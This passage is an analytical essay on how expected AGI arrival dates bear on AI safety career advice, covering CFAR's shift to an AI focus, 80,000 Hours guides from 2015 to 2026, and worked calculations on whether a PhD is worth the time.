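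The announcement upset some supporters. One, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended an early CFAR camp, argued that neutrality protected the quality of the teaching. The lawyer thought that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and promote only ways of thinking that supported that worry. They would also struggle to notice failure, because few people can tell whether AI risk has fallen, whereas anyone can check whether the climate is still warming. The lawyer was happy for half of CFAR's seminars to be for AI researchers but thought that reserving all of them for that group would do more harm than good, even for AI safety.

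A supporter of the change replied that this left out the value of coordination. If everyone at CFAR knows that everyone else is committed to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on one another, which is harder if the organisation still presents itself as neutral.

Others thought neutrality was useful for AI safety itself. One participant in a workshop that May was willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose ideas the participant doubted. Some people who cared deeply about AI safety told Salamon that CFAR should stay neutral because an explicit focus on AI would put off newcomers. The best evidence of CFAR's influence supports their view, since it comes from the period when CFAR was officially neutral. Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn attended its workshops before helping to found the Future of Life Institute, whose conference, in one commenter's view, did much to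 win Elon Musk's support.

Nine days after the announcement, Salamon promised in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016) that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, including information that its staff thought pointed to the wrong conclusions. She said CFAR was too small to promote every use of rationality equally. She also admitted that she had handled the question of its mission badly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed poor planning.

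One commenter suggested creating a second organisation devoted to thinking about AI, just as Open Philanthropy had split from GiveWell instead of replacing it. This would have met most of the objections, but it would have needed more staff and money than CFAR had. At least two donors said they would probably or certainly stop giving, and one of them offered to give more than before to anyone who started a neutral replacement.

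## What 80,000 Hours advised and which dates it assumed

Like CFAR, 80,000 Hours covered many causes and came to think AI mattered most, but it kept its broad remit until 2025. Between 2015 and 2019 it published several guides to working on AI safety. The guides seldom included an expected arrival date for advanced AI, but advice to spend years on a degree or to start in a junior government job is good only if enough time remains afterwards.

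### From a career review to a priority

An early example is 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), which summarizes a longer career review. The staff wrote it because many people they coached wanted to do this research. They did not judge whether the problem deserved priority, and referred readers to Bostrom, GiveWell and others for that.

After talking to academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies, 80,000 Hours concluded that some employers had more trouble finding good researchers than raising money. It said this was recent and might reverse. It also warned that academics did not yet fully respect the field, though people who left it could fall back on jobs in the technology industry.

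The review's summary gives no arrival date. It calls a doctorate the natural next step, though some people could skip it, so the staff were implicitly planning for a reader who would do most of their useful work after about 2020. The fallback jobs would limit that reader's losses if the field failed, but would not help if advanced AI arrived before they finished the degree.

80,000 Hours first gave a date in April 2016, when *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced its profile of AI as a problem to work on. According to the announcement, many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence "sometime during this century", a range of 84 years, which is longer than a reader's career.

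Recent events influenced the timing of the announcement more than a forecast did. In March, AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Ten years later, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), Todd recalled a "mini call to action" in 2015 or 2016, prompted by that match, the founding of OpenAI and Bostrom's book.

Todd did not follow the advice himself, and now almost wishes he had. He told 80,000 Hours that he had thought building the effective altruism movement suited his skills better, and that much about AI was still uncertain. People who wanted to do good in general could also move to another cause if it proved more pressing. This is Ord's argument for flexible resources, which was most persuasive while advanced AI seemed far off.

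### The profile of 2017

Wiblin's (2017) fuller profile, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, put the problem in 80,000 Hours' first tier, among the most pressing that a person could work on. He rated the depth of the investigation as medium, meaning that staff had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise and probably still had gaps in their understanding.

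| Factor | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |

None of the scores depends on when in the 100 years AI arrives. Neglectedness refers to spending in 2017, whereas Cotton-Barratt's models use the total work done before AI arrives. A reader who expected AI in 2035 would therefore have got the same ranking as one who expected it in 2050.

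The arrival date modestly affects what a given cut in risk costs. Cutting a 1% to 10% risk by one per cent lowers it by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. If donors had to keep the effort doubled until AI arrived, at $10 million a year, the cut would cost $180 million with arrival in 2035 and $330 million with arrival in 2050. That 1.8-fold difference is small beside the tenfold range in the estimate of the risk itself.

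Experts gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving this century. Wiblin answered people who thought it was too early to start by citing the roughly 10% chance that it would arrive within 10 to 20 years. So the ranking depended on the whole century, while the argument for starting immediately depended mainly on the next two decades.

He also saw "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers" in technical work. He was describing the job market of 2017, but somebody who began training because of this claim would be looking for a job several years later. Even in 2017 the surplus was uneven, and Wiblin noted that groups unable to get academic grants, such as MIRI, still needed money. He thought earning money to give away was a reasonable option for people who did not suit the other roles.

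Some of the other roles would help almost at once. Wiblin estimated that about half of a research organisation's staff do work other than research. One of his examples was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's projects between 2011 and 2015, while its director was writing a book, and helped it grow from 5 staff to 16. Another was Niel Bowerman, a physics student who gave up a plan to work on climate policy and helped the institute raise £3 million. An experienced manager could do this work whether AI was 5 or 50 years away.

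Wiblin ranked three choices for people interested in policy. Those already qualified should join a group such as FHI. Others should work on the policy problems that AI was already causing. If they could not do that, they should take whatever job would build their skills, contacts and credibility fastest and "wait for a chance" to do something more relevant. The last choice depends on that chance coming late enough for them to have prepared.

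### Research first, practice later

Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, covered policy careers at greater length the same year in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. He argued that society urgently needed answers to questions such as how to avoid an arms race and how openly to publish AI research. He gave three reasons. Solutions could take a long time to put into practice. Some questions were easier to settle before AI was advanced and powerful interests had taken fixed positions. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so surprisingly sudden advances were possible.

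Yet he told readers without clear credentials in long-term AI issues that it might make sense to spend "the next few years" gaining knowledge and experience. He expected that practicing long-term AI policy, as opposed to researching it, would not become especially critical for years.

The two pieces of advice are consistent because they concern different stages of one process. In 2017 there were few good proposals for a civil servant to carry out or a campaigner to promote. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. Research was the bottleneck, so any delay to it would delay the later stages.

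Suppose, for illustration, that the research takes five years from 2017 and that turning it into laws and agreements takes another eight, so the process ends in 2030. Each year's delay in starting the research pushes that date back by a year. But a graduate can spend the first five years as a congressional aide without delaying the process, and by 2022 will know how Congress works, in time to help turn the research into laws by 2030.

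The plan works badly if AI arrives in 2025, because that would leave only three of the eight years planned for laws and agreements. Brundage's warning about sudden advances covers that case, but his advice to people without credentials does not.

In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview that accompanied the guide, Wiblin asked whether Brundage was trying to predict what would happen and when. Brundage thought this was very difficult to do with much confidence, and often unnecessary. For example, a government preparing for terrorists to use autonomous drones needs to know what near-term technology will allow, but not when the first attack will happen.

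He compared AI policy in 2017 to AI safety a few years earlier, when *Superintelligence* had given people words for the problem but nobody had a concrete research agenda. As an example of the kind of proposal he wanted, he suggested that developers might have to accept safety monitoring in return for access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power, though he said this idea was not fully worked out.

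He also named a step that governments could take without further research, which was to employ people who understand AI. If such steps exist, practical work did not have to wait for research quite as much as the guide implied.

The guide's reading list includes a 2016 White House report, and Brundage singled out for scrutiny its claim that governments should do the same things today whatever their time horizon. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy gave the three questions he most wanted answered. One was which milestones would best show progress towards transformative AI, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years. He thought capable, self-directed people could test themselves by spending 50 to 500 hours on questions like this.

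### A narrow window

In September 2017 a project manager who recruited for FHI's AI strategy programme took the same reasoning further, in advice the manager no longer endorses. The manager argued that the field was short of people who could turn vague, tangled questions into clear ones that others could study. This talent was rare, and the only good sign of it was having done such work before. Until those few people made progress, most others could not contribute directly, however able they were.

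The recruiter thought early policy could do lasting damage, because it is hard to reverse a law you recently lobbied for and easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Only three recommendations to governments seemed safe: funding safety research, committing to use AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. A fourth, joint research projects between governments, was tentative.

The advice for everyone else was to build up skills and get into influential positions, especially in the US federal government, because nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive. If the questions took long to answer and AI came soon, a great many prepared people might have to act at short notice, within a very narrow window.

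The window is the time between the answers and the arrival of AI. If the answers come in 2027 and AI in 2045, people have 18 years to act, and someone who starts preparing in 2027 can still be useful. If AI comes in 2030, they have three years, and only those who had already prepared can help. An earlier date therefore makes preparation more valuable, unless AI arrives before the answers do, in which case the opportunity to use that preparation never comes.

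Readers mostly objected to the idea of waiting. One pointed out that others would write the policy in the meantime. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were starting programmes on AI. This reader thought mistakes made early would be easier to correct, and that people who joined the debate late would have less influence. Another reader thought useful interventions in some areas might be possible only within the next one to five years, and doubted that anyone could foresee every pitfall without trying some policies.

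A third compared the strategists to clever outsiders theorising about hospitals. Someone with years in medicine could refute most of their theories in minutes. If governments and companies are equally hard to understand from outside, strategists need colleagues who have worked in them. This is a better reason to take a government job than the recruiter's, because the experience would help researchers even if the window never opened.

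### Advice for people who were keeping their jobs

Most members of the effective altruism community were not going to become strategists or officials. Raymond Arnold, writing online as Raemon (2017), addressed *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment* to those who thought AI was probably the most important problem but doubted they had the talent to help.

Unlike most advisers of the time, Arnold gave a range of dates. AI might be 5 years away if DeepMind was further ahead than it admitted, 20 years away if general AI needed only a couple more breakthroughs beyond deep learning, or much further away. Arnold advised people to prepare for each possibility.

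Arnold did not say which advice suited which date, but most of it is easy to match:

- **Useful within 5 years:** give at least 1% of income to groups such as MIRI and FHI, and help to run conferences and workshops.
- **Useful within about 20 years:** learn machine learning well enough to join a leading AI company and influence its direction.
- **Useful mainly later:** take on group projects that teach people to notice what needs doing, until they can found an organisation or offer an existing one rare skills.

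The third kind of preparation is flexible but slow. Arnold was also wary of sending everyone without obvious expertise into community building, which could produce organisers who recruited only more organisers.

Arnold thought mainstream politics was practically useless for aligning AI, because it was even harder than getting companies to cooperate. Arnold thought it made more sense to influence the 6 to 20 companies that might be working on general AI when it first became possible. Brundage disagreed and thought government posts could be hugely influential. The expected arrival date of general AI matters here, because a graduate has little chance of gaining political influence in 5 years but a fair chance in 20.

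Several commenters thought that good ideas were not leading to actual work. One, who had seen proposals for new charities go unused for years, promised to publish a list of open projects by 25 March or pay another commenter £100, and published it on the 25th. Another warned against public campaigning by people who knew little about AI, since outsiders already had a reputation for dominating the subject. Both points are reasons to prefer small, concrete tasks, which also make sense if advanced AI arrives early.

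### The case for Washington

In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published the article *Working in US AI policy* by Niel Bowerman, its specialist in AI policy careers. He argued that a significant number of people should become experts in American policy on the long-term effects of AI. He drew on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several other advisers and researchers.

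Bowerman worried most about a race in which companies or countries neglect safety to stay ahead. Governments could help cause or prevent such a race, and he thought good outcomes were more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. According to the summary 80,000 Hours posted for the effective altruism community, there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant policies.

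The only date in the summary is "one day". A person who joined the government in 2019 at 25 would be 30 if advanced AI arrived in 5 years, 45 if it arrived in 20 and 60 if it arrived in 35. They would probably be writing briefings for someone else at 30, but might be deciding policy at 45 or 60. The advice therefore made sense if AI was perhaps 10 to 35 years away, and recent graduates could expect little from it if AI came sooner.

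80,000 Hours acknowledged that many people on this path might have little effect over a whole career. It described the option as high-risk and high-reward, and thought it worthwhile because the work would be remarkably important in some scenarios. Open Philanthropy's 20-year window rested on the same expected-value reasoning, but a person with one career is less able than a foundation to spread resources over many scenarios.

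### Moving the date by 15 years

The advice depended on dates it did not state, so a reader who had planned for AI in 20 years might have needed a different plan after learning that it was only 5 years away.

| Advice | Date given | What the reader should change |
|---|---|---|
| Research career review, 2015 | None | Look for useful work that needs no further degree |
| Wiblin's profile, 2017 | About 10% in 10 to 20 years, over 50% this century | Keep the problem, but prefer support roles and donations to slow preparation |
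| Brundage's guide, 2017 | None, but policy practice is years away | Start research and practice together, and rely on people already in office |
| Arnold's advice, 2017 | 5 years, 20 years or much longer | Give money and help existing groups, and drop slow skill-building |
| US policy article, 2019 | None | Go into government only with a good chance of a relevant post soon |

Changing the assumed date doesn't change the choice of problem in any row, but it changes the next step in most of them, especially for people at the start of their careers. An experienced manager, a researcher who already had the right skills, or an official who already dealt with technology could join FHI under either date.

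Moving the date later, from 20 years away to 35, changes the advice much less. The graduate should still train and the official should still seek promotion, but the balance between recruiting and research shifts towards recruiting. Omitting dates was therefore fairly harmless to readers who guessed too early, and riskier for those who guessed too late.

Readers could not easily correct for this, because someone who read that a doctorate was the natural next step could not tell whether the staff had judged arrival within 10 years unlikely or had not considered it. A sentence such as "this plan makes sense if AI is at least 10 years away" would have let readers apply their own estimates.

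### The turn towards early dates

When it announced a new strategy, 80,000 Hours (2025) called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It said it would now put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so the earlier date changed how much of its effort went to AI but not the ranking.

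The staff kept their old articles online but expected to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI. They raised the bar for listing other jobs on their job board. The one-on-one advisers had to change less because they already prioritized people interested in AI. The staff also saw an opportunity to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". The FHI recruiter's window was similar, though the recruiter had wanted most policy work to wait until the strategy was clearer.

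The announcement revived the argument over CFAR's neutrality. One critic wanted a separate organisation for AGI, arguing that 80,000 Hours had spent 13 years building a reputation as a place to compare causes and that smaller groups could not soon replace it. The critic added that if AGI was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

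A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still create one. They said the harder question was how to use the people it already had, and that its existing site did not convey the urgency the staff felt. They added that work on pandemics or nuclear weapons would still count if it helped AI go well.

The critic's case is stronger if AGI arrives earlier than assumed. If it arrives in 2045, a site that attracts people through many causes has 20 years for some of them to move to AI. Todd gave much the same reason in 2016 for building a broad movement. If AGI arrives in 2030, few of those people will move in time.

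Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* reports that the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from 50 years in 2020 to five. This moved the expected date from about 2070 to about 2031, more than twice the 15-year shift tested above. Wiblin's profile holds up fairly well against the newer estimate, since the 10% chance he cited covered 2027 to 2037.

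Speaking to 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, existing methods stop improving and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

Todd thought most people should not plan for the first scenario, although some advise everyone to do so because the world will be least prepared for it. A new graduate can do little by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. Meanwhile, each person's leverage falls as others join the field. He thought the best year to aim for was where these two trends cross, somewhat later than the first scenario.

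A person should keep preparing for as long as their ability grows faster, in proportion, than their leverage shrinks. Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year, and a graduate's ability grows by 60% a year for three years, 30% a year for the next four, and 10% a year after that. The value of a year of the graduate's work, ability times leverage, is multiplied by 1.28 a year in the first period (1.6 × 0.8), 1.04 in the second and 0.88 in the third. It peaks after seven years, at about 2.5 times its starting value. An established expert whose ability grows by only 10% a year is already past the peak and should act now.

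Most of the graduate's gain comes in the first three years, when the value rises to 2.1 times its starting point. The next four years add only 17%. If there is more than about a 15% chance that AI arrives during those four years and makes the preparation worthless, the graduate should plan for three years of preparation rather than seven. A forecast can therefore justify a much shorter plan without making it sensible to skip preparation.

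Todd accordingly advised people to move faster than the guides of 2015 to 2019 had. He described people who had moved into AI safety within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field, applying widely and completing a project to show employers. Many organisations told 80,000 Hours that they were short of operations staff, for work such as management, hiring and accounting. Todd also encouraged people to donate, and no longer accepted that money could do little in the field. METR, which measures how close AI is to automating AI research, had told him that it had about 30 good projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

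According to Todd, many of the people whom 80,000 Hours advised before 2020 to work on AI risk now lead teams. He gave the example of Neel Nanda, a mathematics undergraduate who had expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers who helped him find internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally. Todd chose which successes to report, and he did not say how many people took the advice and left the field. But a student who started in 2016 had at least ten years, which is about as long as the advice in the early guides implicitly required.

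In November 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced its 2019 article with a new guide to American AI policy, *The US AI policy landscape*. The guide's first rule for choosing a job is still to build career capital, the skills, credentials and connections that make a person more useful later. 80,000 Hours recommends this because nobody can predict exactly when or where the important decisions will happen.

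## Whether to train first or start work at once

People who build career capital to prepare for important decisions have to choose how long to spend on it. One example is the machine learning doctorate, which usually takes four to six years and which 80,000 Hours had called the natural next step for safety researchers since 2015. In late 2018, two people who had left doctorates described a route into the field that might take only a few months.

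### The route through graduate school

Batty (2017) described the standard route in *Machine Learning PhDs*, an 80,000 Hours career profile. An American doctorate usually lasts five or six years, and students spend the first two taking classes. A British one usually lasts four years and consists only of research, but universities often want applicants to have a master's degree first. Admission depends almost entirely on evidence that the applicant can do research, and Batty thought students should put off graduating until they had finished a paper. Somebody who takes a two-year master's degree to get research experience will therefore spend at least six years on the route, even in Britain.

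Batty recommended the doctorate mainly because universities and companies expected their researchers to have one, and too few people had the skills for technical safety research. A doctorate also gave people credibility in AI policy and a well-paid fallback, since the median machine learning engineer earned $150,000 a year. The main drawbacks were isolation, low pay and the length of the course, and students who dropped out lost most of the value. Batty thought a doctorate was probably not worth the time for industry jobs that were not pure research.

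Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave an employer's view to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Leike had followed the standard route, with a master's degree in Germany, a doctorate in Australia and six months at the Future of Humanity Institute. His team wanted to hire more people with a machine learning doctorate or similar experience, but few of them were excited about safety. He cared about research skills rather than the degree, and mentioned Google Brain's residency as another way to gain them. But he had noticed that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed.

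Leike also thought people were too eager to start safety research. He suggested building skills first and switching to safety late in the doctorate or after it. Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, was more worried about people working outside safety first. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he objected to sending people who care about safety into general AI research, but made an exception for very junior researchers using it to improve their skills.

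### Six weeks instead of six years

The faster route leads to a job as a research engineer, who builds and runs the experiments that researchers design. Catherine Olsson had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years, and Daniel Ziegler had left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford after two weeks. Both explained their choices to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*. Olsson, by then at Google Brain, also wrote a guide to go with the interview, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). It has roughly five steps:

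1. Check the entry requirements, which are a technical degree or similar experience and enough programming skill to pass a Google interview.
2. Learn the basics of machine learning from an online course, for a few hours a week if necessary.
3. Spend at least 200 hours writing and debugging well-known algorithms, after reading a few dozen important papers in one subfield.
4. Send the study plan to the team you hope to join, and ask what to leave out.
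5. Apply, and if no safety team makes an offer, take a one-year residency or a related job.

Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, or 40 weeks for someone with a job who can spare five hours a week. Some safety teams were also hiring software engineers with no machine learning experience, who could skip the second and third steps.

Ziegler's preparation took six weeks. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, recommended about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them, spending about two hours on each, and wrote their own versions of a handful of the algorithms, which took between two and ten days each. They sometimes worked 12 hours a day, and one bug took them a week to find. OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job, and he started at OpenAI in May 2018, about four months after he settled on the plan.

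Neither Olsson nor Ziegler gave an expected arrival date for advanced AI as a reason for leaving graduate school, and Olsson's guide doesn't mention such dates. Olsson found the work solitary and slow. Ziegler knew too little machine learning and had no research plan of his own that he believed in, and a genetic test had just wrongly suggested that he had a heart condition. Dates had more influence on Ziegler's other choices. He went into AI partly because he thought it might transform the world soon, and he preferred OpenAI's work to MIRI's partly because people were more likely to use such methods in the next couple of decades.

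Six weeks understates what the route requires. Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT, research experience and a place at Stanford, and people inside OpenAI told him what to study. He said his knowledge was still shaky at the end and that few people had tried the same thing. Olsson stressed luck, since OpenAI happened to be hiring when she left her doctorate in 2016. A couple of good software engineers tried out for OpenAI's safety team but gave up because they found machine learning too frustrating. Even so, Olsson thought most software developers could make the move if they had time to retrain. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours updated the guide to note that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018.

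Olsson and Ziegler thought some people should still do a doctorate. Engineers could already work on some safety problems, but others needed people who could make progress without an agreed method. Christiano had taken a doctorate in theoretical computer science before he worked on safety, and Olsson expected that kind of path to go well for others. She advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree to a doctorate, because students need to know how to motivate themselves without assigned tasks. After a few months at OpenAI, Ziegler felt much better prepared for a doctorate than when he had started one.

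### How much a doctorate has to add

Suppose that a doctorate takes six years, during which the student produces nothing useful. Advanced AI arrives in T years, and safety work done after that counts for nothing. Someone who starts work at once does T years of it. Someone who trains first does T − 6 years, each worth m times as much. Training pays only if m × (T − 6) is greater than T, which means that

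m > T / (T − 6)

The table gives the value that m has to exceed, with the same calculation for a four-year British doctorate and a one-year residency.

| Years until AI arrives | Six-year doctorate | Four-year doctorate | One-year residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

If AI is 40 years away, a six-year doctorate is worthwhile if it raises a person's yearly output by 18%. The doctorate has to raise output by 43% if AI is 20 years away, and by 150% if AI is 10 years away. A doctorate that doubles yearly output is worthwhile if AI is more than 12 years away, and one that raises it by half is worthwhile if AI is more than 18 years away.

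Nobody has measured m, and it depends on which jobs a person is comparing. Leike said that employers usually required a doctorate for research posts, so for many people the choice was between becoming a researcher in six years and becoming an engineer in one. The engineer's work can be valuable too. Ziegler took over programming that Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had been doing, which gave them more time to think about their ideas. Ziegler and Olsson believed they were learning more on the job than they would have in a doctorate. If so, m is smaller than it looks, because people who start at once also improve.

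### Students who publish and dates nobody knows

The calculation assumes that students produce nothing, but many publish useful research. If a student loses L years of output by training, the condition becomes m > 1 + L/(T − 6). A student who is half as productive as a worker loses three years' output in six, so m must exceed 1.75 if AI is 10 years away and 1.21 if it is 20 years away. If beginners in ordinary jobs also produce half as much as they will later, the student loses nothing, and any improvement makes the doctorate worthwhile.

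The date is also uncertain. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 10, 20 or 40 years. Someone who starts at once can expect 18.75 years of work, and someone who trains for six years can expect 13, so m has to exceed 1.44. That threshold is almost the same as if AI were certain to arrive in 20 years. The doctorate is wasted if AI arrives in 5 years, but the late cases contain most of the working years. Planning for the middle date, 15 years, would raise the threshold to 1.67 and make training look worse than it is.

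This average gives a year of work the same value whenever AI arrives, but Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model does not. In the earlier example, a field of 50 people growing 10% a year does about 305 researcher-years of work in 5 years and about 22,000 in 40. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra year of work therefore matters about 70 times as much if AI arrives in 5 years as it does if AI arrives in 40. The table shows how much this changes the answer.

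| Assumptions, with arrival equally likely in 5, 10, 20 or 40 years | m has to exceed |
|---|---|
| Every year of work counts equally | 1.44 |
| The same, and students are half as productive as workers | 1.22 |
| Work counts for more when fewer people have contributed | 3.3 |
| The same, and students are half as productive as workers | 2.1 |
| Work counts for more when fewer have contributed, students produce nothing, and a late rush adds 3,000 researcher-years | 1.9 |

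The weight a person gives to early arrival therefore matters more than the uncertainty itself. A doctorate that improves output by half is worth taking for someone who counts every year equally, but not for someone who accepts the logarithmic rule and expects no late rush.

People also change their minds about dates while they are training. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* describes its writer's shift, between 2016 and 2018, from expecting advanced AI in 25 to 100 years to thinking ten years plausible. A student who started a six-year doctorate in 2016 would have had four years left by then. If AI was ten years away, finishing would be worthwhile if m exceeded 1.67, whereas a new student would need m to exceed 2.5. With one year left, the threshold would be 1.11. Earlier expected dates should therefore affect the decisions of people who are about to apply much more than those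 of people who have nearly finished.

### Whether the date should matter much

A master's student at the University of Amsterdam raised the problem in an online forum post, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* Recent progress had led the student to put the probability of human-level AI within 15 years at about 50%. The student had planned to do a doctorate and become a safety researcher, but was now considering engineering because it required much less training. The student thought the choice depended on personal fit, on which role would be more valuable just before human-level AI, and on how being an engineer in one year compared with being a researcher in five or six.

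If advanced AI arrived in 15 years, the student, who had one year left of a master's degree, would have 14 working years. A doctorate of four or five years would have to raise the student's yearly output afterward by 40% to 56% to make up for the time it took. That is not much for someone who enjoys research more than engineering, as this student did, but a 50% chance of arrival within 15 years includes some chance of arrival before the doctorate ends.

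Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought that people deciding whether to train first paid too much attention to dates. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), he used a Metaculus forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027. It gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If AGI had not already arrived, the chance that it was more than six years away was 45% (41/91), so a six-year delay would cut the value of a career by a little more than half. Training that more than doubled a person's impact would therefore still be worthwhile, even with a median date only four years away.

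He added that nobody should trust such forecasts very far, and that anyone who doubts them should spread the probability over a wider range of dates. But he conceded that this also puts more weight on very early dates.

Lawsen also thought a doctorate was more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, apart from the classes in the first year or two of an American one. Collin Burns, for example, had published a notable paper on alignment in his second year. People who go straight to work also spend their first years learning, so a doctorate replaces their least productive years. In the calculation above, both points reduce L. Some careers require a doctorate, so skipping it often means taking a different path rather than reaching the same job six years earlier. Lawsen still thought it was a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether an employer would hire you without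 one. He also noted that academics find it harder than company staff to work on the most advanced models, which matters more if today's methods lead to AGI soon.

One commenter replied that Lawsen had shown that personal fit matters a lot, but had not shown that expected arrival dates matter little. The commenter argued that if those dates had moved earlier, fewer people should be taking doctorates, and those who do should need a better fit. Lawsen doubted that a community could usefully plan how many people should do what.

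Both points can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that m varies evenly among applicants from 1 to 3. If AI is 40 years away, 91% of them should train. At 20 years 79% should, and at 10 years only 25% should. The change from 20 years to 10 should alter the plans of more than half of applicants, but not those near either end of the range. Someone with an m of 2.8 should train in both cases, and someone with an m of 1.2 in neither.

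Another commenter argued for more urgency because the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived. The commenter therefore estimated that a year of work in 2023 was worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of work in 2033. That estimate is a little high, since growth of 10% to 20% a year multiplies a field by 2.6 to 6.2 in ten years. The commenter also cited serial depth as a reason to start early.

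Lawsen answered that nearsightedness favours later work, and that experienced research leaders may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. He saw arguments both ways on changing plans. Students can leave a doctorate if they come to expect AI sooner, and it is harder to enter one late. But someone who learns that AI is early because it has arrived has no time to switch, while someone who learns that it is far off can still go back and train.

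The two agreed about part of the range. The commenter said that moving a median date from 25 years to 20 would not matter much, but the chance of AI within 10 years could matter a lot. The simple calculation gives the same result. To make up for the time it takes, a six-year doctorate must raise later yearly output by 32% if AI is 25 years away and 43% if it is 20 years away, but by 150% at 10 years and 300% at 8.

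*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a later forum post, said that a doctorate locks people in for three to seven years and recommended direct work to anyone who mainly wanted skills or credibility. It also denied that machine learning researchers need the degree. That differs from what Leike had said about hiring in 2018, and may partly reflect how much employers had changed since then. But an independent researcher who had avoided a doctorate, largely because of the pay, told Lawsen that it had been harder to learn rigorous methods, publish papers and gain credibility without one.

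### Todd's advice for three scenarios

In a summary of Todd's May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) reports that forecasters he trusted gave a 10% chance that AI would start automating AI research that year, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028. The table compares Todd's three scenarios with a doctorate running from autumn 2026 to 2032.

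| Scenario | Timing | The doctorate | Todd's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AGI between 2028 and 2030 | Ends too late | Established people can concentrate on this case |
| Medium | Automated AI research in the early 2030s | Ends at about the same time | Most younger people should aim for this case and build skills quickly |
| Long | A plateau that could last decades | Leaves most of a career | Build more career capital and explore more options |

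If the three scenarios mean arrival in 3, 8 and 30 years and are equally likely, a six-year doctorate is worthwhile if it raises yearly output by more than 58%, and a one-year fellowship is worthwhile if it raises it by more than 8%. The commenter who argued with Lawsen had suggested that someone who thinks short, medium and long dates equally likely might put 70% of their effort into the short case and 15% into each of the others. With those weights, the doctorate has to double yearly output to be worthwhile, and the fellowship has to raise it by 15%.

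The quick route that Todd recommended fits these numbers. He told 80,000 Hours that people should ask organisations they might join what to do over the next three months to be the best candidate, and should apply for fellowships, which last from three months to two years. He said anyone who gets an offer should take the best one and reconsider after a year or two. He warned that many of these jobs attract a lot of applicants, and advised those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as at a start-up or in a government department.

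Engineering work has also changed since Ziegler spent a week looking for one bug. Todd said engineers now direct groups of AI agents and feel busier, because they can't review code as fast as the agents write it. He expected the skills AI still lacks to become more valuable until it can do nearly everything. Someone entering the field as an engineer in 2026 therefore can't rely on writing code well and needs to be good at judging it.

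Someone who prepares for the short scenario and turns out to be wrong can usually make a new plan for the medium one, provided they have not closed off too many options. A student who prepares for the medium scenario may finish too late to help, but Todd thought many students should take that risk.
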